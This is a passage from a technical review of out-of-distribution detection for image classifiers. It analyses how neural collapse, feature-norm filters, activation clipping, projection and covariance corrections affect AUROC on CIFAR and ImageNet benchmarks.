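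An image from an unseen class should score low because training never moved that class's features towards any weight vector. Training moved the features of cat photographs towards the cat vector and those of trucks towards the truck vector, but it included no apples. The lowest possible score depends on the number of classes and feature dimensions. With three evenly spaced classes in a plane and weight vectors of length one, a feature can be at most 60° from the nearest weight vector, so its score cannot fall below 0.5. With ten evenly spread classes, the lowest possible score within their nine dimensions is 1/9, and a feature halfway between two classes scores 2/3. But a ResNet-18 has 512 feature dimensions, and a feature perpendicular to all nine scores zero.

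The argument is weaker for near-OOD images. A network that has learned to recognise dogs by fur, ears and muzzles will detect the same features in a fox. Training taught the network to map these features towards the dog vector, so they pull the fox towards it too, even though that fox was not in the training data.

Liu and Qin tracked a ResNet-18 through 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and found that, from early in training, CIFAR-10 images had a higher average cosine than SVHN's images of house numbers. By epoch 50, their full detector, which adds a term for feature length, reached an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for MSP. So the pattern becomes useful for detection long before collapse is complete. Across the six OpenOOD sets, the proximity score alone averages 90.5%, between MSP at 89.8% and KNN at 92.2%. One likely reason KNN does better is that it compares an image with the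 actual training features, so it can follow the shape of a cluster that hasn't shrunk to a point.

### Distances to all the classes

Distances to classes other than the nearest also help detect OOD images. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) computed the Mahalanobis distance from each test image to every class mean. For ID images, the smallest distance was small and the rest were large and similar. For OOD images, the smallest distance stood out less. The variance of the distances across classes was therefore higher for ID images, and Kim and Yoon proved that this must be true under certain conditions.

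Their first theorem assumes that the class means spread out evenly, with a distance $K$ between any two, and that every ID feature lies within $\epsilon$ of its own class mean, where $\epsilon < K/2$. When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, one squared distance is 0 and the other $C - 1$ are $K^2$, so the variance across classes is

$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

If features deviate from their means, the variance can fall, but never below this value times $(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma = \epsilon\sqrt{2C / (K^2(C-1))}$. For ten classes whose centred means have length one, the limit is 0.44. If features deviate by up to 0.3, the variance is at least 0.22.

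The second theorem compares ID with OOD. It uses centred features scaled to length one, and class means of length $R \le 1$. The variance is strictly higher for every ID image than for an OOD image $x$ that satisfies

$$\max_c \left| x^\top \mu_c \right| < \frac{R(R - \epsilon)}{\sqrt{C-1}},$$

where $x$ stands for the scaled feature vector. Even with perfectly collapsed classes, the right-hand side is only $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, or 0.33 for ten classes. A fox whose features have a cosine of 0.5 with the dog mean falls outside the guarantee. For 1,000 classes the bound drops to 0.032. A random direction in the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50 would usually exceed that for at least one class, so on ImageNet the theorem does not even cover features that have nothing to do with the classes.

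A corollary drops the condition on OOD images but adds one on ID images: their features may deviate from the class mean only within the space that the class means span. The variance for an OOD image can then equal that of an ID image but never exceed it. A short calculation explains why. The squared distance from $x$ to a class mean is $1 + R^2 - 2x^\top\mu_c$, and only the last term differs between classes. For evenly spread means, this gives

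$$\text{Var}_c \lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \frac{4R^2\rho}{C-1},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the squared length of $x$ that lies in the span of the class means. In this idealised geometry the variance depends on $\rho$ alone.

In the three-class example, a feature exactly on the first class mean has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3 to the three means, with a variance of 2. A feature perpendicular to the plane has squared distances of 2, 2 and 2, so it can be detected by its variance of 0. But a feature in the plane that points directly away from the first class has squared distances of 4, 1 and 1, and its variance is also 2. Variance can therefore be used to detect that a feature has left the plane, but not to determine its direction within the plane.

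That fits the results. Kim and Yoon call the corollary's assumption an idealised limit, and they checked only whether $\rho$ is higher for ID images on average. It was, in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes. But used alone as a score, the variance reaches an AUROC of only 59.91% on ImageNet, averaged over three networks. Adding it to a Mahalanobis score on unit-length features, which already measures the distance to the nearest class, raises the average from 87.75% to 88.64% on ImageNet and from 90.80% to 91.12% on CIFAR-10.

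### When the classes do not fit

For the mean feature vectors of $C$ classes to be evenly spread, with the same angle between every pair, the feature space needs at least $C - 1$ dimensions. Four directions in a plane, for example, cannot all be the same angle apart. If they are spaced at 90°, each is 90° from two of the others and 180° from the third. The 1,000 ImageNet classes therefore need at least 999 feature dimensions, but ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has 768.

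| Network on ImageNet | Feature dimensions | Mahalanobis, features of length one | With variance added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 87.05 | 88.24 | 1.19 |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 88.29 | 89.49 | 1.20 |
| ViT-B | 768 | 87.90 | 88.20 | 0.30 |

The variance formula suggests what goes wrong. If the class means fill all 768 dimensions, no feature can lie outside their span, so $\rho$ is 1 for both ID and OOD images. If the means were also as evenly spread as 768 dimensions permit, every feature would have the same variance. Kim and Yoon found that ViT-B did best when they computed the variance over only the 500 nearest classes, while the other two networks did best with all 1,000.

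Three networks are weak evidence for a rule because they differ in many ways besides feature dimension. Spare dimensions also do not guarantee a large gain. A ResNet-18 has 51 feature dimensions per class on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100, yet adding the variance gains only 0.32 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.05 on CIFAR-100.

The 512 feature dimensions have ample room for 100 classes, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10 either. But more classes leave less of the space outside the span of their means. A feature in a random direction would have, on average, 1.8% of its squared length in the span of the ten CIFAR-10 means, 19% in the span of the CIFAR-100 means and, for a ResNet-50, 49% in the span of the ImageNet means.

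### Whether CIFAR-10 classifiers are more collapsed

The standard measure of NC1 is

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal and $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along the $C - 1$ directions in which the class means differ. The trace adds up the ratio of within-class to between-class variance over those directions. Dividing by $C$ turns the sum into roughly an average ratio, and lower values mean more collapse.

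Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measured collapse in networks trained on four datasets. They used VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. Their values include a second division by $C$, as they note. This does no harm when comparing networks with the same number of classes, but it makes a network with 200 classes look 20 times more collapsed than one with 10. Multiplying by $C$ restores the standard measure:

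| Training data | Classes | VGG-13, reported | VGG-13, standard | ViT, reported | ViT, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.0081 | 0.081 | 0.0120 | 0.12 |
| SuperCIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.0095 | 0.19 | 0.0152 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0079 | 0.79 | 0.0124 | 1.24 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.0021 | 0.42 | 0.0372 | 7.44 |

According to the reported VGG-13 values, TinyImageNet is by far the most collapsed dataset, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are about equal. On the standard measure, however, CIFAR-10 is the most collapsed, five times more than TinyImageNet and almost ten times more than CIFAR-100. In a typical direction, within-class variance is about 9% of between-class variance for the CIFAR-10 networks and about 80% for the CIFAR-100 networks. CIFAR-10 is also the most collapsed dataset for the ViTs.

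SuperCIFAR-100 uses the CIFAR-100 images with 20 broad labels instead of 100 fine ones. The VGG-13 networks have a value of 0.19 with the broad labels and 0.79 with the fine ones, so the division into classes affects collapse even when the images stay the same.

Liu and Qin's appendix partly supports the corrected order. It reproduces plots by Papyan and colleagues that use the standard measure, and Liu and Qin conclude from them that CIFAR-10 features cluster more tightly than ImageNet features in ResNets. They don't quantify the difference or compare CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet.

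Most of the other measures are consistent with this. In the VGG-13 networks, the lengths of the centred class means and the angles between them vary less for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. The exception is the average gap between the cosines and their ideal value of $-\frac{1}{C-1}$, which is 0.245 for CIFAR-10, the largest of the four datasets. But centred means of nearly equal length must have an average cosine close to the ideal, which is −0.11 for CIFAR-10, and the reported standard deviation of the cosines is only 0.065, so the average gap should be no larger than about 0.065. The calculation behind the 0.245 probably differs from the stated definition.

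NC3 depends more on the kind of network than on the dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's measure of NC3 is 0 when weight vectors and centred means match up to scale, and 2 when they are unrelated. It ranges from 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and from 0.85 to 1.27 for the fine-tuned ViTs. The ViTs' weight vectors are poor indicators of where the classes lie, so the reasoning behind the proximity score applies much less to these networks.

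All of these numbers come from training images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set, and detectors have to work on test images. Accuracy gives a rough indication of how well classes are separated on test images. The ResNets that Liu and Qin tested correctly classify 95.06% of CIFAR-10 test images and 76.65% of ImageNet's, and test features cannot be tightly clustered by class if the network assigns nearly a quarter of them to the wrong class. CIFAR-10 classes are therefore probably better separated on test images too, though these measurements do not directly establish it.

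### An experiment in tightening the clusters

If tight clusters help detection, tighter ones should help more. *Don't Collapse Your Features* tested this with CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each feature towards the centre of its class. The study trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with and without the penalty. It took features from an early and a late layer, scaled them to length one and computed the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A small network then combined this distance with the cosine to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. The study trained this small network on CIFAR-10 validation images as ID examples, and on random noise and 5,000 SVHN images as OOD examples.

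CenterLoss did tighten the clusters. The ratio of between-class to within-class distance rose from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy rose slightly, but detection got worse on all three test sets:

| | With CenterLoss | Without CenterLoss | With CenterLoss, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.40 | 93.11 | 93.44 ± 0.13 |
| AUROC, SVHN | 91.63 | 93.72 | 92.33 ± 1.34 |
| AUROC, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 89.55 | 90.79 | 89.30 ± 0.39 |
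| AUROC, random noise | 99.80 | 100.00 | 98.48 ± 2.13 |
| AUROC, average | 93.66 | 94.83 | 93.37 ± 0.85 |

The first two columns each come from one training run with the same random seed. The study repeated only the version with CenterLoss, whose average over the three test sets ranged from 92.09% to 94.48% across five seeds. The run without CenterLoss is above that range, but only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Its result on CIFAR-100 is harder to attribute to chance because it is almost four standard deviations above the mean. A few more runs without CenterLoss would have shown how much of the difference is real.

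The study offers two explanations. The first is that CenterLoss shrinks the space between clusters where OOD images would otherwise fall, but this is hard to reconcile with a tripling of the ratio of between-class to within-class distance. The second is that the Mahalanobis distance gets noisier because the covariance matrix is harder to invert reliably when the features hardly vary in some directions. This is plausible, but it would be a problem with that score, not with tight clusters in general.

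The penalty may also pull in OOD images. To map all dogs to nearly the same point, a network has to discard the differences between dogs, and some of those differences may also distinguish foxes from dogs.

However, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a 2025 study in which Harun and colleagues controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that more collapse improved OOD detection. Kasarla and colleagues, who fixed the class vectors at evenly spread positions before training, also report better OOD detection. The CenterLoss result comes from a single run, so it is a tentative counterexample to the claim that tighter clusters always help.

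### Separation between classes and separation from OOD images

These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish two kinds of separation. Class separation is how tightly the features of each training class cluster relative to the distance between classes, and it can be computed from the training data alone. ID–OOD separation is how far the scores of ID images lie above those of OOD images, and it depends on the choice of OOD images. Measures of neural collapse describe class separation, while AUROC and $d'$ measure ID–OOD separation.

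How well a network separates ID from OOD images depends on the OOD dataset, even when its class separation is fixed. With Liu and Qin's ImageNet ResNet-50, the proximity score has an AUROC of 92.67% on iNaturalist but 66.81% on SSB-hard, although the weights, class means and clusters are the same in both tests. The CIFAR-10 network has better-separated classes, yet its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 87.93%, lower than the ImageNet network's on iNaturalist.

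Class separation can help detection by keeping ID images close to their class means, so that fewer of them get low scores by accident, but it does not directly affect where unfamiliar images land. Suppose every CIFAR-10 test image sat exactly on its class mean, a share $q$ of the OOD images also landed on a class mean, and the rest landed far away. Even with this perfect class separation, the AUROC would be $1 - q/2$, the same limit that stray ID images in an OOD test set impose, and it could rise only if the network mapped fewer OOD images onto its classes. If $q$ were 19%, the AUROC would be 90.5%, close to where post-hoc detectors have levelled off on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets. Real features vary more gradually than this, so 19% is not an estimate of how many unfamiliar images a CIFAR-10 network confuses with its own classes.

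## Why an extra filter adds little when classes are well separated

A filter is an extra term or processing step that removes OOD images a detection score would otherwise accept. Liu and Qin found that one filter raised AUROC by four points on ImageNet but had no effect on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's tight classes may already make unfamiliar images stand out, leaving few for a filter to remove. Alternatively, the filter's signal may not have distinguished unfamiliar images on that CIFAR-10 network. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, although a high starting score does reduce how much any filter can add.

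### A filter based on feature length

The proximity score ignores how long the feature vector is. Liu and Qin add the length back as a separate term:

$$S(x) = \text{pScore}(x) + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here $\lVert h \rVert_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the activations, and $\alpha$ is the filter strength. The reasoning comes from neural collapse. Class means can spread out evenly only if they lie some distance from the origin, so training pushes ID features outwards. Nothing pushes the features of unseen classes outwards, so those features should have smaller norms.

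To choose $\alpha$, Liu and Qin try 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on a validation set whose OOD images are random noise. They then compare the score with and without the filter on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet:

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average AUROC | 90.47 | 90.46 |
| CIFAR-10, average FPR95 | 36.26 | 36.27 |
| ImageNet, average AUROC | 84.41 | 88.56 |
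| ImageNet, average FPR95 | 45.58 | 39.25 |

On CIFAR-10, no AUROC moved by more than 0.01 points on any of the six OOD sets, and no FPR95 by more than 0.09. On ImageNet, AUROC rose on all five sets, by between 2.5 and 7.1 points. (Those five scores average 88.78%, slightly more than the average in the table.)

With the L1 norm, the five ImageNet scores average 88.8%, compared with 85.8% for the Euclidean norm and 84.4% for the largest single activation, which is no better than using no filter. The maximum may do worse because some OOD images trigger a few very large activations, which raise it but have less effect on the sum. The comparison is also a little unfair to the maximum because it used the same four strengths for all three norms. The sum of 2,048 equal activations is 2,048 times the largest one, so even $\alpha = 0.1$ may have been too weak for the maximum.

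Liu and Qin also added the L1 norm to KNN on ImageNet. They report that this raised the average from 82.43% to 86.37%, but the five scores used for the second figure average 85.37%, so the gain was probably 2.9 points instead of 3.9.

### When a second signal helps

The normal model behind $d'$ also predicts how much a filter should add. Take two scores and scale each so that its standard deviation is 1 among the ID images and among the OOD images. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their separations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them within each group. The weighted sum $S_1 + aS_2$ then has a difference in means of $d_1 + a d_2$ and a variance of $1 + a^2 + 2\rho a$, so its separation is

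$$d'(a) = \frac{d_1 + a d_2}{\sqrt{1 + a^2 + 2\rho a}}.$$

If the scores are independent, the best weight is $a = d_2/d_1$, and the separations combine like the sides of a right triangle:

$$d' = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$$

With correlation, the best weight is $a = (d_2 - \rho d_1)/(d_1 - \rho d_2)$, as long as $d_1 > \rho d_2$, and

$$d'^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - \rho d_1)^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The gain is zero when $d_2 = \rho d_1$. The second score then separates the two groups, but only as well as expected from its correlation with the first score.

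The next table applies these formulas to a filter with $d_2 = 1$, which would have an AUROC of 76% by itself.

| AUROC without filter | Independent, best weight | Correlation 0.3, best weight | Independent, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63.8% | 78.5% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 92.0% |
| 99% | 99.25% | 99.0% | 98.4% |

An independent filter adds 0.62 to $d'$ in the top row, 0.26 in the middle row and 0.15 in the bottom row. AUROC also rises less for the same increase in $d'$ when it is already high. Together, these effects shrink the AUROC gain from almost 15 points in the top row to a quarter of a point in the bottom row.

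Correlation between the filter and the original score hurts strong detectors more. At an original AUROC of 90%, a correlation of 0.55 cancels the filter's benefit, while at 99% a correlation of 0.30 is enough. A badly chosen weight also hurts strong detectors more. With equal weights, the filter lowers AUROC once the original score is above about 95.6%, even if the filter is informative and independent of that score.

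Liu and Qin report the L1 norm's own AUROC on ImageNet, which allows a test of the formula for independent signals:

| OOD set | Proximity score | L1 norm alone | Predicted for the sum | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 66.81 | 68.80 | 74.4 | 73.90 |
| NINCO | 80.20 | 68.28 | 83.5 | 83.46 |
| iNaturalist | 92.67 | 90.86 | 97.6 | 96.95 |
| Textures | 91.87 | 88.16 | 96.6 | 96.63 |
| OpenImage-O | 90.51 | 78.47 | 93.7 | 92.98 |

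The predictions are within 0.8 points on every set. This suggests the two signals are nearly independent on this network, which makes sense because the proximity score divides out the length of the centred feature. But errors from correlation, weighting and non-normal scores could have cancelled out, so the match is at most supporting evidence.

For KNN plus the norm, the same calculation predicts an average of 88.2%, but the actual average across the five sets is 85.4%. The choice of weight explains at least part of this gap. On SSB-hard the sum scores 64.29%, lower than the norm alone, which could not happen with a well-chosen weight. The sum used the same weight on all five sets, chosen from candidates a factor of ten apart.

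Using a single weight also gives mixed results on ViT-B/16. The filter raises AUROC on SSB-hard from 87.16% to 88.86%, but lowers it from 93.15% to 92.88% on NINCO and from 98.87% to 98.79% on iNaturalist. Small errors in the weight matter much less, because $d'(a)$ is flat near its maximum. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, changing $\alpha$ by 40% in either direction lowered AUROC by less than 0.4 points.

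### Why the norm did nothing on CIFAR-10

Liu and Qin give both explanations. They write in their main results that strong clustering makes the filter unnecessary on CIFAR-10, and in their ablation that the L1 norm fails to capture how close OOD features are to the origin on this ResNet-18.

A lack of room for improvement can't be the main reason the filter adds little on CIFAR-10. The proximity score averages 90.47% there. On ImageNet it started at similar or higher scores, and the filter still added 2.5 points on OpenImage-O (from 90.51%), 4.8 on Textures (from 91.87%) and 4.3 on iNaturalist (from 92.67%). KNN also reaches 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of features, so those features contain information that the proximity score doesn't capture.

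On ImageNet, the norm alone averages 78.9%. By the combination rule, an equally informative, independent norm would have raised CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 93.8%, a gain of 3.3 points compared with 4.4 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10's higher starting score therefore explains roughly one point of the difference in gains between the two datasets.

The norm should also remain useful when clusters are tight. If every class shrank to a point and all the points were equally far from the origin, all ID features would have nearly the same norm. Even a slightly shorter OOD feature would then be easy to spot, although the collapse itself cannot make OOD features shorter.

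Another detector in the same comparison gives an indirect measure of the norm on CIFAR-10. GradNorm, which dates from 2021, takes the gradient, with respect to the output weights, of the divergence between a uniform distribution and the predicted probabilities. Its score is the L1 norm of that gradient, which works out as

$$S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \lVert h \rVert_1 \sum_c \left| p_c - \tfrac{1}{C} \right|.$$

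With ten classes, the sum on the right is 1.8 if the network puts all its probability on one class and 1.6 if it splits the probability evenly between two. The sum varies so little that the feature norm largely determines the ranking. The ImageNet results are consistent with this, since GradNorm scores three to six points higher than the norm alone on every set.

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, GradNorm averages an AUROC of 56.66%, barely better than chance. The norm alone is probably no better, since GradNorm's other factor should tend to favour ID images. An independent signal with an AUROC of 57% could raise the proximity score's AUROC by at most about 0.2 points.

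The failure is specific to the network. GradNorm averages 87.29% on a DenseNet-101, an image network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, with the same training set and six OOD sets. Liu and Qin even illustrate short OOD features with a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using house numbers as the OOD images. They trained that network themselves, while the benchmark network comes from OpenOOD. Differences in training may therefore determine whether the norm is informative, even when the architecture and dataset are the same.

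The filter strength that Liu and Qin give for CIFAR-10 may be a misprint. They list $\alpha = 0.01$ for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet, but they report in their ablation that validation selected a low strength on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, in effect switching the filter off. The two values are not directly comparable, because activations differ in number and scale between networks. Still, the scores look like those of a filter that is switched off. If the norm were pure noise, a change of 0.01 AUROC points would mean that the filter term varied only about 3% as much as the proximity score. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the sum of 512 activations could then vary only about three times as much as the proximity score, which seems too little.

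The unchanged CIFAR-10 score therefore doesn't show what effect a well-weighted norm would have had. The GradNorm result is better evidence that the effect would have been small on this network.

### How ReAct and ASH change the activations

Some filters change the feature vector before computing a score from it. ReAct, from 2021, cuts off every activation above a threshold $c$:

$$h_i^{\text{ReAct}} = \min(h_i, c)$$

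The output layer then computes new logits from the clipped features, and the detector takes their energy score. Clipping is meant to limit the few abnormally large activations that unfamiliar images can trigger, because these produce a high logit and false confidence. Liu and Qin set the clipping threshold at the 90th percentile.

ASH, from 2022, removes small activations instead. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, describe its best-performing version, ASH-S, in these steps:

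1. Add up all the activations of the image to get $s_1$.
2. Set the lowest $p$ percent of them to zero.
3. Add up the remaining activations to get $s_2$.
4. Multiply the remaining activations by $e^{s_1/s_2}$.

A later method, SCALE, uses the same factor but applies it to all the activations and sets none to zero.

Suppose an ID image has the activations 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 1, and an OOD image has 7, 1, 0 and 0. If the output weights are all 1, both images get a logit of 8. ReAct with $c = 3$ leaves the ID logit at 8 and lowers the OOD logit to 4. When ASH removes half the activations, $s_1/s_2$ is $8/5.5$ for the ID image and $8/8$ for the OOD image, which gives logits of 23.6 and 21.7. SCALE gives logits of 34.3 and 21.7. All three methods separate the images because the OOD image concentrates its activation in one unit.

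If OOD images don't have this pattern, clipping and pruning only discard information. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the energy score reaches 90.00%, ReAct 89.32% and ASH 77.41%. On the DenseNet-101, with the same six OOD sets, the three methods reach 92.00%, 93.11% and 92.50%. Changing the activations therefore hurts detection only on the ResNet-18, where GradNorm also fails. Presumably, the size and concentration of that network's activations carry little information about whether an image is familiar.

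### A norm filter that works on CIFAR-10

Hassan and colleagues show that a similar filter can help on CIFAR-10. Their method, Catalyst, uses the activations just before the network averages them over the image. At that stage each of the $n$ feature channels is still a small grid with one value per image region. Catalyst takes the mean, the standard deviation or the maximum of each grid, clips it at a threshold $c$, and adds up the results:

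$$\gamma(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(f_i(x), c)$$

It then multiplies the original score by $\gamma$. For KNN it divides the distance by $\gamma$, because a large distance indicates an OOD image.

The version that uses the mean is in effect a clipped L1 norm, since the channel means are the last-layer features. The maximum and the standard deviation add information that averaging loses. For example, a grid with values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a grid with values 4, 0, 0 and 0 both have a mean of 1, but their maximums are 1 and 4.

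Hassan and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 93.89% accuracy and the older suite of OOD sets. The mean version raised KNN from 95.00% to 96.18% and energy from 94.17% to 95.74%. The maximum version raised them to 97.45% and 97.10%. These results show that a norm filter can improve detection on CIFAR-10. They don't contradict the earlier failure, because Liu and Qin used a different network and harder test sets.

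On ImageNet, adding $\gamma$ to the score works about as well as multiplying by it, but only with a very low clipping threshold, at or below the first percentile of the activations for ResNet-50. The plain sum has no weight like $\alpha$, so the threshold probably has to shrink $\gamma$ to roughly the scale of the original score. Multiplication avoids this problem because $\log(\gamma S) = \log \gamma + \log S$, so only the relative variation of each factor matters.

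Hassan and colleagues also prove that adding $\gamma$ cannot reduce the difference between the mean ID and OOD scores, as long as the mean of $\gamma$ is at least as high for ID images as for OOD images. AUROC can still fall, because it also depends on the spread of the scores. For example, a detector whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and $d' = 1.81$ has an AUROC of 90%. Adding an independent signal with a mean difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2 raises the difference in means to 1.91 but lowers $d'$ to 0.85 and AUROC to 73%.

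### Keeping only the main directions

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier filter features by projection. They apply principal component analysis to the training features, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. They keep enough of these directions to account for a fixed share of the variance, put them in the columns of a matrix $P$, and reconstruct each feature from them:

$$\hat{h} = PP^\top(h - \mu) + \mu$$

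In the global version, $\mu$ is the mean of all training features and $P$ is the same for every image. The class-predicted version uses the mean and main directions of the class the network predicts. Any detector can then work on $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$.

They measure the effect in AUGRC, which is the share of wrongly accepted images, averaged over all cut-off points when images are accepted in order of their scores. Lower AUGRC is better, so the table shows how much it fell, and negative values mean it rose. Values in brackets were not statistically significant. For comparison, using the best single detector everywhere instead of the best one for each case raises AUGRC by 2 to 3.6 units on average in their ResNet-18 tests.

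| Score | VGG-13, global | VGG-13, class-predicted | ViT, global | ViT, class-predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 24.1 | 18.7 | (−3.56) | −20.0 |
| Cosine to nearest weight vector | 0.34 | −0.67 | (−0.28) | −3.04 |
| GradNorm | 0.61 | 1.13 | 4.92 | 5.91 |
| MSP | 0.07 | −1.33 | 0.55 | (0.22) |
| Energy | (0.01) | (−0.21) | 0.63 | (0.03) |

The Mahalanobis score gains most on VGG-13. Small deviations along directions of low variance can dominate this distance, and projection removes those directions. Much of the gain comes from fixing this weakness, which better scores do not have. Even then, the score is not among the best detectors on VGG-13 in any setting.

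Energy does not change on VGG-13. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that it is already near its ceiling there because the features are well collapsed. A simpler explanation is that projection leaves the logits almost unchanged. If a weight vector $w_c$ lies in the space that the kept directions span, then $PP^\top w_c = w_c$ and

$$w_c^\top \hat{h} = w_c^\top (h - \mu) + w_c^\top \mu = w_c^\top h.$$

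In a collapsed network, the weight vectors point along the centred class means, and the features vary most in those directions. Global projection could therefore hardly change the energy score, however much room for improvement the score had. In the fine-tuned vision transformers, the weight vectors match the class means poorly, and global projection does change the energy score, with a small gain.

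These results show how gains vary by score and architecture. Because they pool networks trained on CIFAR-10, SuperCIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they don't show whether projection helps less on CIFAR-10 than on the harder datasets.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that global projection barely changed the measures of collapse in the VGG-13 networks. The classes became no tighter and no further apart, yet several detectors improved. They infer that the projection acted on the OOD features. They suggest it may remove texture and colour information that OOD images share with the training images, but they present this mechanism as exploratory.

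### Correcting the covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis score can also improve through a different covariance matrix. In Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, the concern is that unusual training images inflate the variance in some directions, and that OOD images lying in those directions then look too close to a class. Their method scales features to length one and adjusts the matrix separately for each test image. It takes the part $f_r$ of the feature that lies in the directions of lowest variance, called the residual space, and subtracts its outer product from the within-class covariance:

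$$\Sigma(x) = \Sigma_W - f_r f_r^\top$$

The score is then the negative Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean under $\Sigma(x)$.

Guo and colleagues say this makes the distance more sensitive in the direction of $f_r$. That is true only if $f_r$ is small. Suppose the variance is 1 in a main direction and 0.01 in a residual direction, and the class mean has no residual part. An image that deviates by 3 in the main direction and 0.05 in the residual direction has a squared distance of $9 + 0.25$. The correction lowers the residual variance to 0.0075, which raises the second term from 0.25 to 0.33.

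If the residual deviation is 0.5 instead, the ordinary squared distance is $9 + 25 = 34$. The corrected variance is $0.01 - 0.25 = -0.24$, so the squared distance falls to $9 - 1.04$, or about 8. The correction has removed nearly all of the residual term. In general, this happens when $p = f_r^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} f_r$ is well above 1, and Guo and colleagues measured values far above 1 on ImageNet. If the class mean has a residual part, the direction of $f_r$ still affects the distance, but its length hardly does. In practice, the method therefore limits residual deviations more than it amplifies them, somewhat like projection and clipping.

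The full method improves on a Mahalanobis score computed on features of length one. With a DenseNet, it raises AUROC from 95.19% to 96.83% for CIFAR-10 and from 89.47% to 92.38% for CIFAR-100. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, it raises AUROC by 4.9 points, from 82.49% to 87.43%.

It's unclear how much of the CIFAR gain comes from adjusting the matrix for each image, because Guo and colleagues did not test the within-class covariance without that adjustment. The adjustment alone gave 95.47% on CIFAR-10 and lowered CIFAR-100 to 88.05%. Most of the improvement came when they also switched to the within-class covariance, which raised the scores to 96.24% and 92.17%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the switch added only 0.4 points, while restricting the adjustment to the residual space added 5.6.

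Guo and colleagues link the larger gain on CIFAR-100 to class separation. They compare their method with fDBD, a detector based on distance to the boundaries between classes. On the DenseNet, fDBD is 0.4 points better than their method for CIFAR-10 and 3.1 points worse for CIFAR-100. They conclude that fDBD needs well-separated classes and that their method does not. But on a WideResNet, their method beats fDBD by 3.9 points on both datasets, so the pattern does not hold across networks.

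### Similar gains in separation, different gains in AUROC

The gains in these studies look much larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, partly because CIFAR-10 scores start closer to 100%. Converting the scores to $d'$ removes most of the difference between the gains, although the conversion is again only approximate.

| Addition | Network | AUROC gain, CIFAR-10 | AUROC gain, CIFAR-100 | $d'$ gain, CIFAR-10 | $d'$ gain, CIFAR-100 |
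|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst (mean) on energy | ResNet-18 | 1.57 | 3.92 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Catalyst (mean) on energy | DenseNet-101 | 1.71 | 5.58 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Catalyst (mean) on KNN | ResNet-18 | 1.18 | 4.58 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Catalyst (maximum) on energy | ResNet-18 | 2.93 | 5.83 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Covariance correction on Mahalanobis | DenseNet | 1.64 | 2.91 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The gains on CIFAR-100 are 1.8 to 3.9 times as large as those on CIFAR-10 when measured in AUROC points, but range from slightly smaller to 1.6 times as large when measured in $d'$. On these networks, a filter improves the separation between ID and OOD images by a similar amount on both datasets, but the CIFAR-10 improvement looks minor in AUROC.

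This does not explain Liu and Qin's result, in which neither AUROC nor FPR95 changed. It also applies only to far-OOD sets, because both studies use the older suite. When Hassan and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images, Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE. They think this is because the network's last-layer features for the two datasets are very similar.

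## What raises detection beyond a fixed classifier's features

A classifier's features limit how well any formula or filter applied to them can detect a given set of OOD images. Going further requires features that better separate those images from in-distribution ones. Researchers have obtained such features by training the classifier differently, showing it outlier images, using large pretrained models, and running a second network alongside the classifier.

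### The limit that the features set

Let $p_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the probability density of the feature vector $h$ for ID images, and $p_{\text{out}}(h)$ its density for a particular kind of OOD image. The likelihood ratio is

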